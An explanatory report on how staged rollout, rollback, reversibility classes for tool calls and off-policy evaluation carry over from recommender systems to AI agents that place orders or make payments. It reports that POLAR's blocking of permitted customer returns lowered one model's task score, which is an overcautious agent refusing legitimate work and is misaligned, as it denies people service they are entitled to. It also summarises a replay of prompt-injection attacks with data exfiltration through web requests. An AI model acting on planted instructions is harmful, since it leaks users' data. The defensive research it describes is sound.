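# Releasing AI agents whose actions cannot be undone or are judged late: how far staged rollout and rollback carry over from recommender and advertising systems

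## How recommender and advertising systems release a new policy

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person next, such as a news story, a film or a job opening. An advertising system does the same with paid messages. Companies change this software often but rarely move everyone to a new version at once. They give it to a small share of users, compare measurements with those of users on the old version, increase the share if the new version does as well, and switch it off if it does worse. AI agents that send payments, delete files or place orders also need a release procedure, and several engineering texts from 2026 prescribe this one. Whether it suits agents depends on what made it work for websites.

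### The terms, on a news site

Suppose a news site chooses one of 20 articles to feature for each visitor. Yahoo's front page once worked much like this, with a pool of about 20 articles that human editors refreshed every hour (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*). A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Here the situation is the visitor, with an age, a location and a reading history, and the action is the article. For example, a policy might show politics to adults and sports to teenagers (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016, *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*). A click counts as 1 and no click as 0, so a policy's average score is the share of visits that end in a click. Releasing a new version of the underlying model means releasing a new policy, even if nobody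 rewrote a rule by hand.

To compare the new policy with the old one, the site runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns visitors to one policy or the other over the same days and compares the two groups' averages. Holidays, big news days and competitors' moves affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance comes from the policy. The site has to test on real visitors because it observes a response only to the article it showed. Off-policy evaluation estimates the responses to other articles from old records, but it has limits.

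A policy can raise clicks and still do damage elsewhere, so companies also watch guardrail metrics, which are measurements that must not get worse, such as crash rate or loading time. A guardrail usually has a numerical threshold. In an advertising auction, *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) passes a candidate policy only if it keeps at least 97 percent of a value score in which one conversion, such as a sale, counts as much as ten clicks. A condition like this, which a policy must meet before it gets more users, is called a gate. The term also covers a condition on a single action, such as approval before a payment.

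In a staged rollout, the company first releases the new policy to a small share of users, which is called the canary stage. The policy must then pass a gate before each expansion to more users. If a guardrail metric falls, the company rolls back. This can mean restoring the previous policy (rollback of the policy) or restoring the previous state of affairs (rollback of the world). The difference hardly matters on a news site, because nothing needs repair after a few thousand people have seen a dull headline, and the next visitor gets the old policy's pick.

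Agarwal and colleagues built a system for Microsoft's news site MSN that waited ten minutes for a click and deployed a newly trained model every five minutes. As data came in, the system could also estimate how the previous best policy would have done on the same visitors, so operators could roll back a new policy if it did worse.

### LinkedIn's ramp

In 2018, LinkedIn worked out a detailed answer to how fast a release should widen. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) reported in *SQR* that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year. An average experiment took four ramps, or increases in traffic, to reach all users, and each ramp lasted about six days. Staff put little thought into the pacing. They spent 6 days on a typical 5 percent ramp and 6.5 days on a 50 percent ramp, and in 2015 they chose over 300 different sequences of ramps.

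Each phase of a release has a separate purpose. The small early stages limit risk, so traffic should increase as soon as the risk looks tolerable, without waiting for a statistically significant result. Engineers measure the new policy's effect at the "maximum power ramp", the traffic split at which a test can detect the smallest difference. The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)), where q is the share of traffic on the new policy. This factor is about 21 at 5 percent and 4 at 50 percent, so an even split gives the most precise comparison. The experiment stays at that split for at least a week, to cover weekday and weekend users, and longer if people are still reacting to the novelty. If engineers then doubt that the servers can handle the load, they add operational stages of a day or less, for example at 75 percent. They can also run a long-term holdout, which keeps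 perhaps 5 percent of users on the old version, usually for over a month, to see whether the effect lasts.

For the early stages Xu and colleagues put "tolerable" into a formula:

R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative change in a metric among the users whom the new version affects, r is the share of traffic it affects, and q is the share of users who would get it next. The functions g and h return r and q, but never less than a set floor, so a very harmful change counts as risky even when it reaches almost nobody. The owner of each metric sets a limit τ, and traffic may rise to q if R(q) ≤ τ. Suppose a policy cuts clicks by 4 percent for everyone it reaches, and the limit is 0.5 percent. The risk is 0.4 percent at 10 percent of traffic, which is allowed, but 1 percent at 25 percent of traffic, which is over the limit. A sequential test, which allows daily checks of the data without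 inflating the error rates, determines whether the risk exceeds the limit.

LinkedIn set that test to be lenient because, according to Xu and colleagues, the company could identify bad experiments quickly. It accepted up to a 20 percent chance of approving a stage whose risk was too high, against a 1 percent chance of holding back a safe one. If seven days of data were inconclusive, the algorithm still recommended increasing traffic. Xu and colleagues also argue that a small stage can cost more than a larger one. A 1 percent revenue loss that is undetectable at 10 percent of traffic costs more over two weeks there than over two days at 50 percent, where it would be detected. This is true (14 days × 10 percent is more than 2 days × 50 percent) as long as the harm builds up gradually and stops when the test stops.

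To test the algorithm, they replayed 484 past experiments. It advanced 71 percent of them to the maximum power ramp in a median of 12 days, about half the time the experiments had actually taken. Its advice was also stable, in that it would still have widened every experiment after seven days at 5 percent if it would have done so after one. The replay measured speed and consistency, but not how much harm the early stages prevented.

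### Microsoft's rings

Microsoft adapted its approach from installed software, where a new build traditionally passes through rings of users, starting with employees, then outside volunteers, then everyone else. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) found this process slow and poor at detecting small changes. Early users differ from the rest, and comparing the weeks before and after a release reliably detects only changes of about 10 percent or more. The paper's "controlled rollout" runs an A/B test inside each ring, and each ring has a different gate that the release must pass.

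| Ring | Users | Duration | Gate to the next ring, or to release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogfood (developers, employee volunteers) | under 100 to several hundred | days to 1 week | People use the feature; no guardrail metric moves by over about 10% |
| Internal (employees) | hundreds to thousands | up to 1 week | Same limit on guardrails; no drop in product use |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Direct benefit shows; no harm to guardrail or success metrics |
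| Production | hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Success metrics or direct benefit improve |

The gates differ because the number of users limits how small a change a test can detect. To detect a relative change Δ in a metric with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each group needs roughly n = 16σ²/(Δμ)² users. If the standard deviation equals the mean, detecting a 10 percent change takes about 1,600 users per group and detecting a 1 percent change takes about 160,000, so a test on a ring of a few hundred employees can detect little except gross faults.

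Among hundreds of Microsoft Office rollouts in 2018, 35 percent of those in the two employee rings changed a guardrail metric significantly, and in 79 percent of these cases the change appeared within three days. Most of the changes were between 10 and 50 percent. Teams could set the system to shut down a rollout automatically if the harm was extreme. Teams found subtler failures in the later rings. Users' comments praised a new default view for Word on Android, but engagement rose only among the about 30 percent of users who edited documents and fell among those who only read them, so the team redesigned the feature.

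### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Both accounts are old, but the routine they describe is still standard. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. The outcomes these companies care about, such as whether people still use the product next quarter, take longer than that to appear. The companies mostly extrapolate from short tests, using a surrogate metric, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow outcome. The participants thought this mostly safe, citing a review of 200 tests at Netflix in which the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time. The slow effects of heavier advertising are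 a harder case.

LinkedIn's experimentation platform for business customers runs over 1,000 experiments a quarter, most for two to four weeks, according to *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025). Before the platform existed, those customers received updates in quarterly batches without an A/B test. For a job-search recommender, *SAGE* (2026) describes selecting a policy on past data, running an A/B test, then releasing the policy to the majority with continued monitoring. Microsoft's guidance for software teams gives an example of a rollout in five rings. It treats 24 hours in a ring as enough to expose most hidden bugs, which is a more modest aim than measuring whether a change is an improvement.

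Guardrails have become more formal. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender that AI agents help to improve, where severe deterioration blocks a change outright, moderate signals go to people for review, and the remaining metrics are only monitored. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that a central board set the tolerable loss, with a calculation that penalises noisy data so that a team cannot pass a guardrail by running too small a test.

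Some language models are already released this way. GitHub tests new models for its coding assistant on a small random fraction of users for 5 to 14 days (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026). Meta ran two randomised safety trials of about a month each before it gave all its engineers AI-written fixes for code review comments (*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, 2025). In both products the model proposes an edit and a developer decides whether to keep it, so a bad suggestion does about as much harm as a bad headline.

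### What the method assumes

The routine rests on four assumptions, which a news site meets so easily that nobody there needs to state them.

- **The set of actions is small.** Yahoo's data set held about 40 million visits over ten days, each with a randomly chosen article. With 20 articles in the pool, that averages over 8,000 showings per article per hour. Even a canary at 1 percent of that traffic tries every option many times.
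- **Effects are reversible.** If rollback of the policy ends the harm, a mistake costs only what it cost while the policy ran. LinkedIn's one-in-five tolerance for approving a risky stage makes sense on that condition. It makes much less sense for an irreversible action, one whose effects the people and tools available cannot restore or adequately make good.
- **Metrics are quick.** The outcome delay, the time between an action and the moment its result can be judged, has to be short compared with the length of a stage. Otherwise the gate opens on no information.
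- **There are many similar, independent cases.** The sample-size formula needs large numbers, and it needs one user's result to be no guide to the next user's.

Treating cases as independent was always an approximation. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, call independence a reasonable assumption for different users. In their 2011 study, they acknowledge that it fails for repeat visits by the same person, who is probably less likely to click on an article after seeing it several times, so they counted consecutive views of the same article as a single visit. The problem is worse in two-sided marketplaces. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) considers a ride-hailing company that pays drivers to serve selected zones. Drivers who move there leave other zones, so the policy also changes conditions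 for the comparison group. Experimenters have special designs for this, which work because the experimenters can specify in advance which cases affect which others.

### An agent that places orders

An open-world agent is an AI system that takes many successive actions in real systems, with no fixed list of situations or actions and no reset. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study a mathematical version of this setting, reasoning that an agent in the real world will probably never meet exactly the same state twice.

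Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent places 200 binding orders a day with suppliers. Nobody can judge an order until 30 days later, when the goods have arrived and the factory has tried them. At full volume, the agent will have placed 6,000 orders before the first result comes in. These orders are unresolved actions, meaning actions the agent has taken whose results are not yet known.

If a new version of this agent is released at LinkedIn's old pace, it handles 5, 10, 25 and then 50 percent of orders for six days each, while the previous version handles the rest. After 24 days the new version has placed 1,080 orders. None of them has a result yet, so no outcome metric has fallen, and the new version takes over completely. By the end of day 30 it has placed 2,280 orders, and the first ten are about to come due. If those ten turn out badly, rolling back the policy takes a moment but leaves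 all 2,280 contracts in force.

A slower schedule helps only to a limited extent. If the orders are split evenly between two versions and the standard deviation equals the mean, a 10 percent difference in quality takes 16 days of ordering to detect, plus the 30-day wait. A 1 percent difference takes 1,600 days of ordering, or more than four years. The orders also differ greatly from visits to a news page. Each combines a supplier, a quantity, a price and delivery terms, perhaps in a mix the agent has never tried, and two orders for the same part compete for the same shelf space.

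Sources disagree on whether agents whose actions cannot be undone or are judged late need a different kind of release or just a more careful one. Some adapt the existing method. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats the improvement of agents as release engineering, with a gate that gives special weight to tasks the old version passed and the new one fails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) prescribes a canary stage with fast rollback, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists A/B tests and canaries for agents, and the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a proposal to promote agents through replay, sandbox, canary, independent review and wider release. Other sources object that the method's guarantees depend on mistakes being recoverable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most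 learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees make this assumption. Its criticism is aimed at algorithms that learn by trying everything, which a canary does not do, but a canary also assumes that early losses are acceptable in exchange for information. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake with it can be undone, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that very few agent systems can reverse an external effect such as a payment. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes a middle position. It keeps the canary and considers a simple traffic split possibly sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises. But it warns that restoring the old configuration does not reverse what an agent has already done outside, and it asks for compensating actions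 wherever the tools have serious consequences, such as a refund, which offsets a payment without erasing it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of an agent's actions have serious outside effects, as a purchase order does.

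## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

The purchasing agent reads stock levels, edits a spreadsheet, negotiates prices by email and places orders. Some of these actions are much harder to repair than others, so before release somebody has to go through the agent's tools and write down what it would take to repair the effects of each one. A news recommender doesn't need this step because all it does is show articles.

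In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a scheme for sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone. It assigns every tool call (one use of a function such as "send email") to one of five classes. The last column of the table shows how the classes apply to the purchasing agent.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Reading stock levels |
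| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | Act, then notify | Editing a private spreadsheet that keeps old versions |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget | An order the supplier will cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights | Ask every time | An order the supplier may or may not agree to cancel |
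| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or anything else nobody can recall or compensate | Never without a person's authorisation | Telling a supplier the most the factory would pay |

A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes assume that the call works as requested, so they do not cover malfunctions. They also do not measure severity. A typing error in a public post and a leaked customer database are both R4, and a compensable order can still be ruinously large. Waghmare and Sufi therefore intend the classes to be used alongside a judgement of severity.

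### What exact restoration takes

R1 is the most permissive class for an action that changes anything, and it has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. An action recorded in an audit log can meet the first requirement and fail the other two.

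The third requirement is why disclosure cannot be undone. Deleting a message or restoring the mailbox from a backup changes what is on the server, but a supplier who has read the factory's top price still knows it and will use it in the next negotiation. Under the scheme, a company may move other actions to a lower class if it documents why, but not disclosures. Side effects, such as the automatic notification guests get when a calendar event changes, are harder to classify. The scheme classifies them by the underlying change, though a stricter reader could count the notification as a disclosure.

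Even a private file is harder to restore than it looks, because other people keep working on it. Suppose the agent edits one paragraph of a document at ten o'clock and a colleague adds another at eleven. If someone notices the agent's mistake at noon and restores the copy from before ten, the colleague's paragraph is lost too.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with four versions of a text file and three ways of recovering it. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's later work every time. A more careful method, which restores the copy only if nobody has edited the file since, kept that work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the mistake and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, the merge failed and left the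 file unchanged.

Databases and version control gave similar results. The usual way to undo the creation of a database table is to delete it, but if someone has added a row since then, that row is deleted too, and the database still looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, the usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place. The same undo also failed to restore Git's record of an unfinished merge, which contradicts the R1 label that Waghmare and Sufi had given to committing. A recovery test that only compares the result with the starting state would have passed the deleted table, so the test also has to check separately that later work survives.

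They picked these cases to test particular claims, so the failures can't be used to estimate how often recovery fails in practice. The edits also came one after another, and nobody tested what happens if a colleague is typing during the restoration.

### One tool, several classes

A tool's name is often not enough to determine its class. A database tool may accept any command written in the query language SQL. A command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. So Waghmare and Sufi's rules move a call to a lower class only if it matches a narrowly defined safe form, not merely because it lacks words like "delete". Even their AI-assisted review wrongly suggested class R0 for a tool that searches a web page, because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

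Whether an action can be undone depends on its surroundings as much as on the call's arguments. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed browser tabs, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a rich editor, which has formatting buttons. Editing a private file can be R1 if the system has confirmed a backup, but the call returns to its original class if the backup fails. The agent's earlier actions matter too. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but the requested address can carry data out. Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" therefore treats a call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

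Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, likewise reports that a command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes honest mistakes in which an agent believes that a shared resource is a test resource, or that someone else's code branch is its own. A gate that classifies the call from the agent's account of the context will let such a mistake through, because that account is wrong. The gate needs to get the facts from another source, such as ownership records.

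This problem is growing because agents increasingly use general-purpose tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to tools that change something, measured by downloads, rose from 27 to 65 percent. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. A tool that clicks the mouse can't be classified by whether its actions can be undone, because that depends on which button it clicks.

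### How good are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with AI assistance. They put 333 in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). So more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible by default, before any rule about a tool's arguments lowers its class.

To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 (50.7 percent) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. This is weak evidence for or against the labels' accuracy, because Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the tools, approved in batches ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample also heavily overrepresented the rare classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match to about 74 percent.

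The breakdown by class is more worrying than the total, because Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 sampled R1 labels, compared with 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels. Sufi moved 15 of the other R1 labels to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. In R1, an agent changes something and tells people afterwards, so wrongly labelling an action R1 removes a check that someone else would have required. Part of the disagreement comes from unclear cases involving notifications, and part from different assumptions about who would carry out the recovery.

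Developers already attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive" to many MCP tools, but these are a poor substitute for the registry's classes. Among 481 tools with comparable hints, the hints implied a different class from the registry's for 118. No combination of hints can mark a tool as "compensable", and ten tools that the registry lists as R4 carry a read-only hint. If a company required approval from R2 upwards and relied on the hints, 20 tools that need approval under the registry's classes would run without it, and 41 others would be stopped unnecessarily.

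To see how the classes would have affected agents at work, Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two public benchmarks and counted the calls at which each policy would have paused for approval. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted hostile instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

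The session guard would have paused before that action in all 29 cases. A simple rule requiring confirmation before every write would have done so in 18. The other 11 cases depend on the guard treating web requests as possible leaks. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reading, the guard's total fell to 18. The replay therefore supports watching for data that leaves through apparently harmless reads, but it offers no evidence that the five-way classification stops more attacks than the simple rule.

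The classes also did not save people any work. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the session guard would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run each. A replay also cannot show what would have happened after a request. A person might have approved the attack, or the agent might have found another route after a refusal. The software applied its rules correctly in all 738 checks, but the researchers derived the expected answers from those same rules.

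### Computing reversibility from the tools

Hand-written labels are slow to produce and, as the review suggests, easy to dispute. Two other schemes from 2026 try to derive more from them.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions can be made acceptable by a further step, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. For irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, no compensation exists or it costs too much. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would call it R4 if the recipient is an outsider. Zhai and colleagues judge an action by whether the user can still get an acceptable result, and Waghmare and Sufi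 by whether the world can be returned to its earlier state. A correction gives the user an acceptable result if the email had the wrong meeting time, but not if it revealed a trade secret, and it doesn't restore the earlier state in either case.

Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds halfway through a task. They prove that if a completed action conflicts with the new instructions, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it, and if the action was irreversible, no algorithm can satisfy the instructions in full. The proof follows directly from the definitions of the action classes. In practice, it means that a more capable model cannot overcome these limits once the agent has acted. Better tools can help, such as an ordering system with a cancel function, and so can a plan that puts the irreversible steps last.

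Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with nine such tools out of 12 has a ratio of 0.75. The ratio is easy to calculate before release, but it counts tools, not calls. They infer that at least a quarter of this agent's actions will, on average, carry unavoidable costs. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but an agent might check stock a thousand times for every order it places.

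Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, compute a score for each call. Experts first record which tools undo which others. Before the agent makes a change, the program looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores each step from 0 to 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the experts' confidence in that entry.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds at that moment, and 0 otherwise.
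- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks any call below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, a compensating step with a loss of 0.10 scores 0.81 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.15 scores 0.765 and fails. Somebody chose these numbers, so they are less precise than their decimals suggest.

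Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but one model lost 0.24 points on the shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have been entitled to.

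One of their own checks also casts doubt on the gains. They removed every kind of undo entry except exact inverses. The airline has no exact inverses, so POLAR refused almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. For weak models on these tasks, refusing to act seems to help about as much as working out whether an action can be undone. The benchmark measures task completion, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so how much harm POLAR prevented is unknown.

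### Learning reversibility from experience

Robotics researchers have tried to do without the labels. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and a robot that knocks its work off the table has to wait for a person to put it back. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy alongside the one that does the task. This reset policy learns to return to the starting position and, in the process, to estimate how likely a return is. If a proposed action would push the estimate below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without lengthening the training. On a simulated pushing task, the method reached the usual reward with half the manual resets.

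The order of events also gives a clue to whether an action can be undone. For example, whole glasses turn into broken ones, never the reverse. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a program to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably happens between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that this method looks only a fixed distance ahead and applies one threshold to very different situations. Its own method instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility based on the agent's experience, and adds a rollback step.

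Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested a range of such methods on simulated robots, with an adjustable setting for how hard mistakes are to escape. As they raised it, all but one of the agents that learned without outside resets ended up permanently trapped. The exception fell into the trap during training but eventually learned a safe route. No agents were permanently trapped in versions with the same layout but escapable traps.

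They also found a basic flaw in judging by the order of events. The method can detect an object falling out of reach, but it cannot detect afterwards that the object is lost. Once the object lies still, each moment looks like the one before, forwards or backwards, just as it does for an object resting safely on the table.

A warning helps only if it comes while the agent can still do something else. When a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table, a learned monitor could tell states that led to a fall from safe ones at least 97 percent of the time in all but the easiest setting. But when the cube started very close to the edge, it fell in 95 percent of runs, whether the robot had no protection, the learned monitor or perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable. The arm could not reach round to stop the cube.

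These methods carry over poorly to agents that make payments and publish content. Shaik and Venkataraman could check whether a state was recoverable by saving the simulation, trying different ways out of that state, and reloading it. A company cannot repeat a real payment a thousand times to measure how often it gets the money back. It can let the agent practise on a copy of its database, but it cannot copy its suppliers or customers.

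### Counting what is lost

None of the methods so far distinguishes well between a small irreversible effect and a large one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show why this matters. If an agent pays the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, breaking a hundred vases costs it no more than breaking one. They propose to count the options that an action destroys:

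d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(s_now; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all possible states of the world. R measures how easily the agent can reach s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The formula compares the present state, s_now, with a baseline s′, the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. If there are ten states, all fully reachable from the baseline, and an action permanently puts four of them out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. If it puts only one out of reach, the penalty is 0.1. In a test where the agent had to move a box out of its way, this penalty was enough to make the agent push the box to where it could still be moved, and not into a corner.

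What the agent learns to prevent depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues put an agent in a sushi restaurant where a diner is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt, which can't be undone. The agent took the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was when the baseline was the starting state, but left the diner alone when the baseline was inaction, because the diner would have eaten the dish anyway.

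They subtract the penalty from the task's reward instead of forbidding irreversible actions outright, because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. POLAR blocks such a necessary action when it stops a customer's return, and a purchasing agent that never commits to an order would be useless. Calculating the penalty exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states and a simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it is feasible only in very small artificial worlds. Companies with real agents still have to judge the size of a loss separately.

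### How common are irreversible actions?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best available count. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models and had Claude classify each one. Claude judged 0.8 percent of the actions irreversible. This is far below the 21.5 percent of tools that Waghmare and Sufi put in R4, but the first figure is a share of calls and the second is a share of tools. Agents may use an irreversible tool, such as one that sends email, much less often than tools that read and edit files.

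The 0.8 percent figure has several weaknesses. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.8 percent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable, so the figure also depends on how irreversibility is defined. Some of the calls came from safety tests and had no real effect. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding sessions with many small edits. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and the share may well have changed since, given the trend that Stein found.

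Even when few calls are irreversible, a long task can be likely to contain at least one that is. If each call has the same chance p of being irreversible, independently of the others, a task of n calls contains at least one irreversible action with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.008, that probability is about 8 percent for 10 calls, 55 percent for 100 and 98 percent for 500. Shaik and Venkataraman use the same product to show that an agent nobody resets will eventually get trapped if the risk at every step stays above some minimum. For office agents, the calculation counts irreversible actions whether or not they are mistakes. A 500-call task would contain four on average, and the user might have wanted all of them.

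The assumption of independence is wrong because irreversible calls cluster. An agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that tidies code may never do anything irreversible. Suppose 8 percent of the calls are irreversible in one out of ten 100-call tasks, and none are in the rest. The overall share is still 0.8 percent, but only about 10 percent of tasks contain an irreversible action, not the 55 percent that independence implies. Depending on the clustering, the figure for 100-call tasks could be anywhere between 0.8 and 80 percent. Anthropic could not narrow this range because it had no reliable way to link calls from its customers' agents into tasks. A company that keeps logs of its own agent can directly count the tasks that contain irreversible actions.

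## Estimating from records how a new agent would behave

A company's logs cover only what its current agent did. A new version will act differently, and the company wants to know how its actions would turn out before any supplier deals with it. This is a counterfactual question about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the same situation. News sites and advertisers answer such questions with off-policy evaluation, which puts nobody at risk.

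### One choice among 20 articles

While the old policy runs, the site records each visitor's details, the article it showed, the probability with which the policy chose that article, and whether the visitor clicked. For each record, an analyst then divides the new policy's probability of choosing the same article by the old policy's. This ratio is the importance weight. Finally, the analyst multiplies each result by its weight and averages over all N records:

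estimate = (1/N) × Σ (new probability / old probability) × result

Suppose the old policy picked among 20 articles at random, so each had a probability of 0.05, and the new policy would show a football story to a certain kind of visitor with probability 0.2. A recorded click on that story by such a visitor counts as four clicks, because the new policy would show it four times as often. With clicks weighted this way, their average over the recorded visits correctly estimates the new policy's click rate, but only if the old policy had some chance of showing every article the new policy might choose.

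If the new policy always picks one particular article for each visitor, the weight is 20 when the record matches that choice and 0 when it doesn't. Li and colleagues therefore kept only the matching records from Yahoo's front page, about one in 20, and averaged their clicks. To check the method, they applied it to a policy that was serving other visitors on the same ten days. The estimates were very close to the policy's real click rates, both for individual articles and for each day. Business rules missing from the logs sometimes forced an article onto the page, but they changed the live click rates of different policies by roughly the same factor, so comparisons between policies still held.

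### Fifty choices in a row

A purchasing agent makes a chain of choices, each of which affects the next. In the standard calculation, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, set out, the weight of a whole task is the product of the weights at its T steps:

w = (new₁/old₁) × (new₂/old₂) × … × (new_T/old_T)

A supplier who gets the same email after the same history is as likely to accept it from the new version as from the old one, so the suppliers' probabilities cancel out of this product and nobody has to model their behavior. But the products become extremely uneven.

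Suppose the old version splits its orders evenly between two suppliers and the new version sends 66 percent to the first. The weights at one step are 1.32 and 0.68. They average 1, and their squares average about 1.1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* shows that N weighted records are worth roughly N divided by the mean squared weight. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight for a sequence of steps is the product of the mean squared weights at each step.

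| Steps in a task | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 records are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 9,091 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3,855 |
| 50 | 117 | 85 |
| 200 | 190 million | 0.00005 |

A value below one means in practice that a single record outweighs all the others. To have 85 useful records at 200 steps, the company would need about 16 billion records. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that the relation is a rule of thumb based on many approximations, so the 85 is only a rough guide. But the exponential growth, which Liu, Tang and colleagues named the "curse of horizon", doesn't depend on the rule.

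The estimates also tend to be too low. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) shows that the weight of a typical long record shrinks towards zero, while a very rare record gets an enormous weight that keeps the average correct in theory. A real data set will probably lack the rare record, and then the estimate is too low. A company estimating financial damage this way will usually underestimate it.

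Liu, Tang and colleagues weight each step separately instead of multiplying the ratios from every step. A step's weight is the usual ratio for the action, multiplied by how often the new policy reaches that situation compared with the old one. In their example, the situations form a ring, and the two policies mostly move round it in opposite directions but visit every situation equally often. The second factor is therefore 1, and each step needs only the action ratio, however many steps there are. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill report that, under suitable conditions, the variance of this method grows with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

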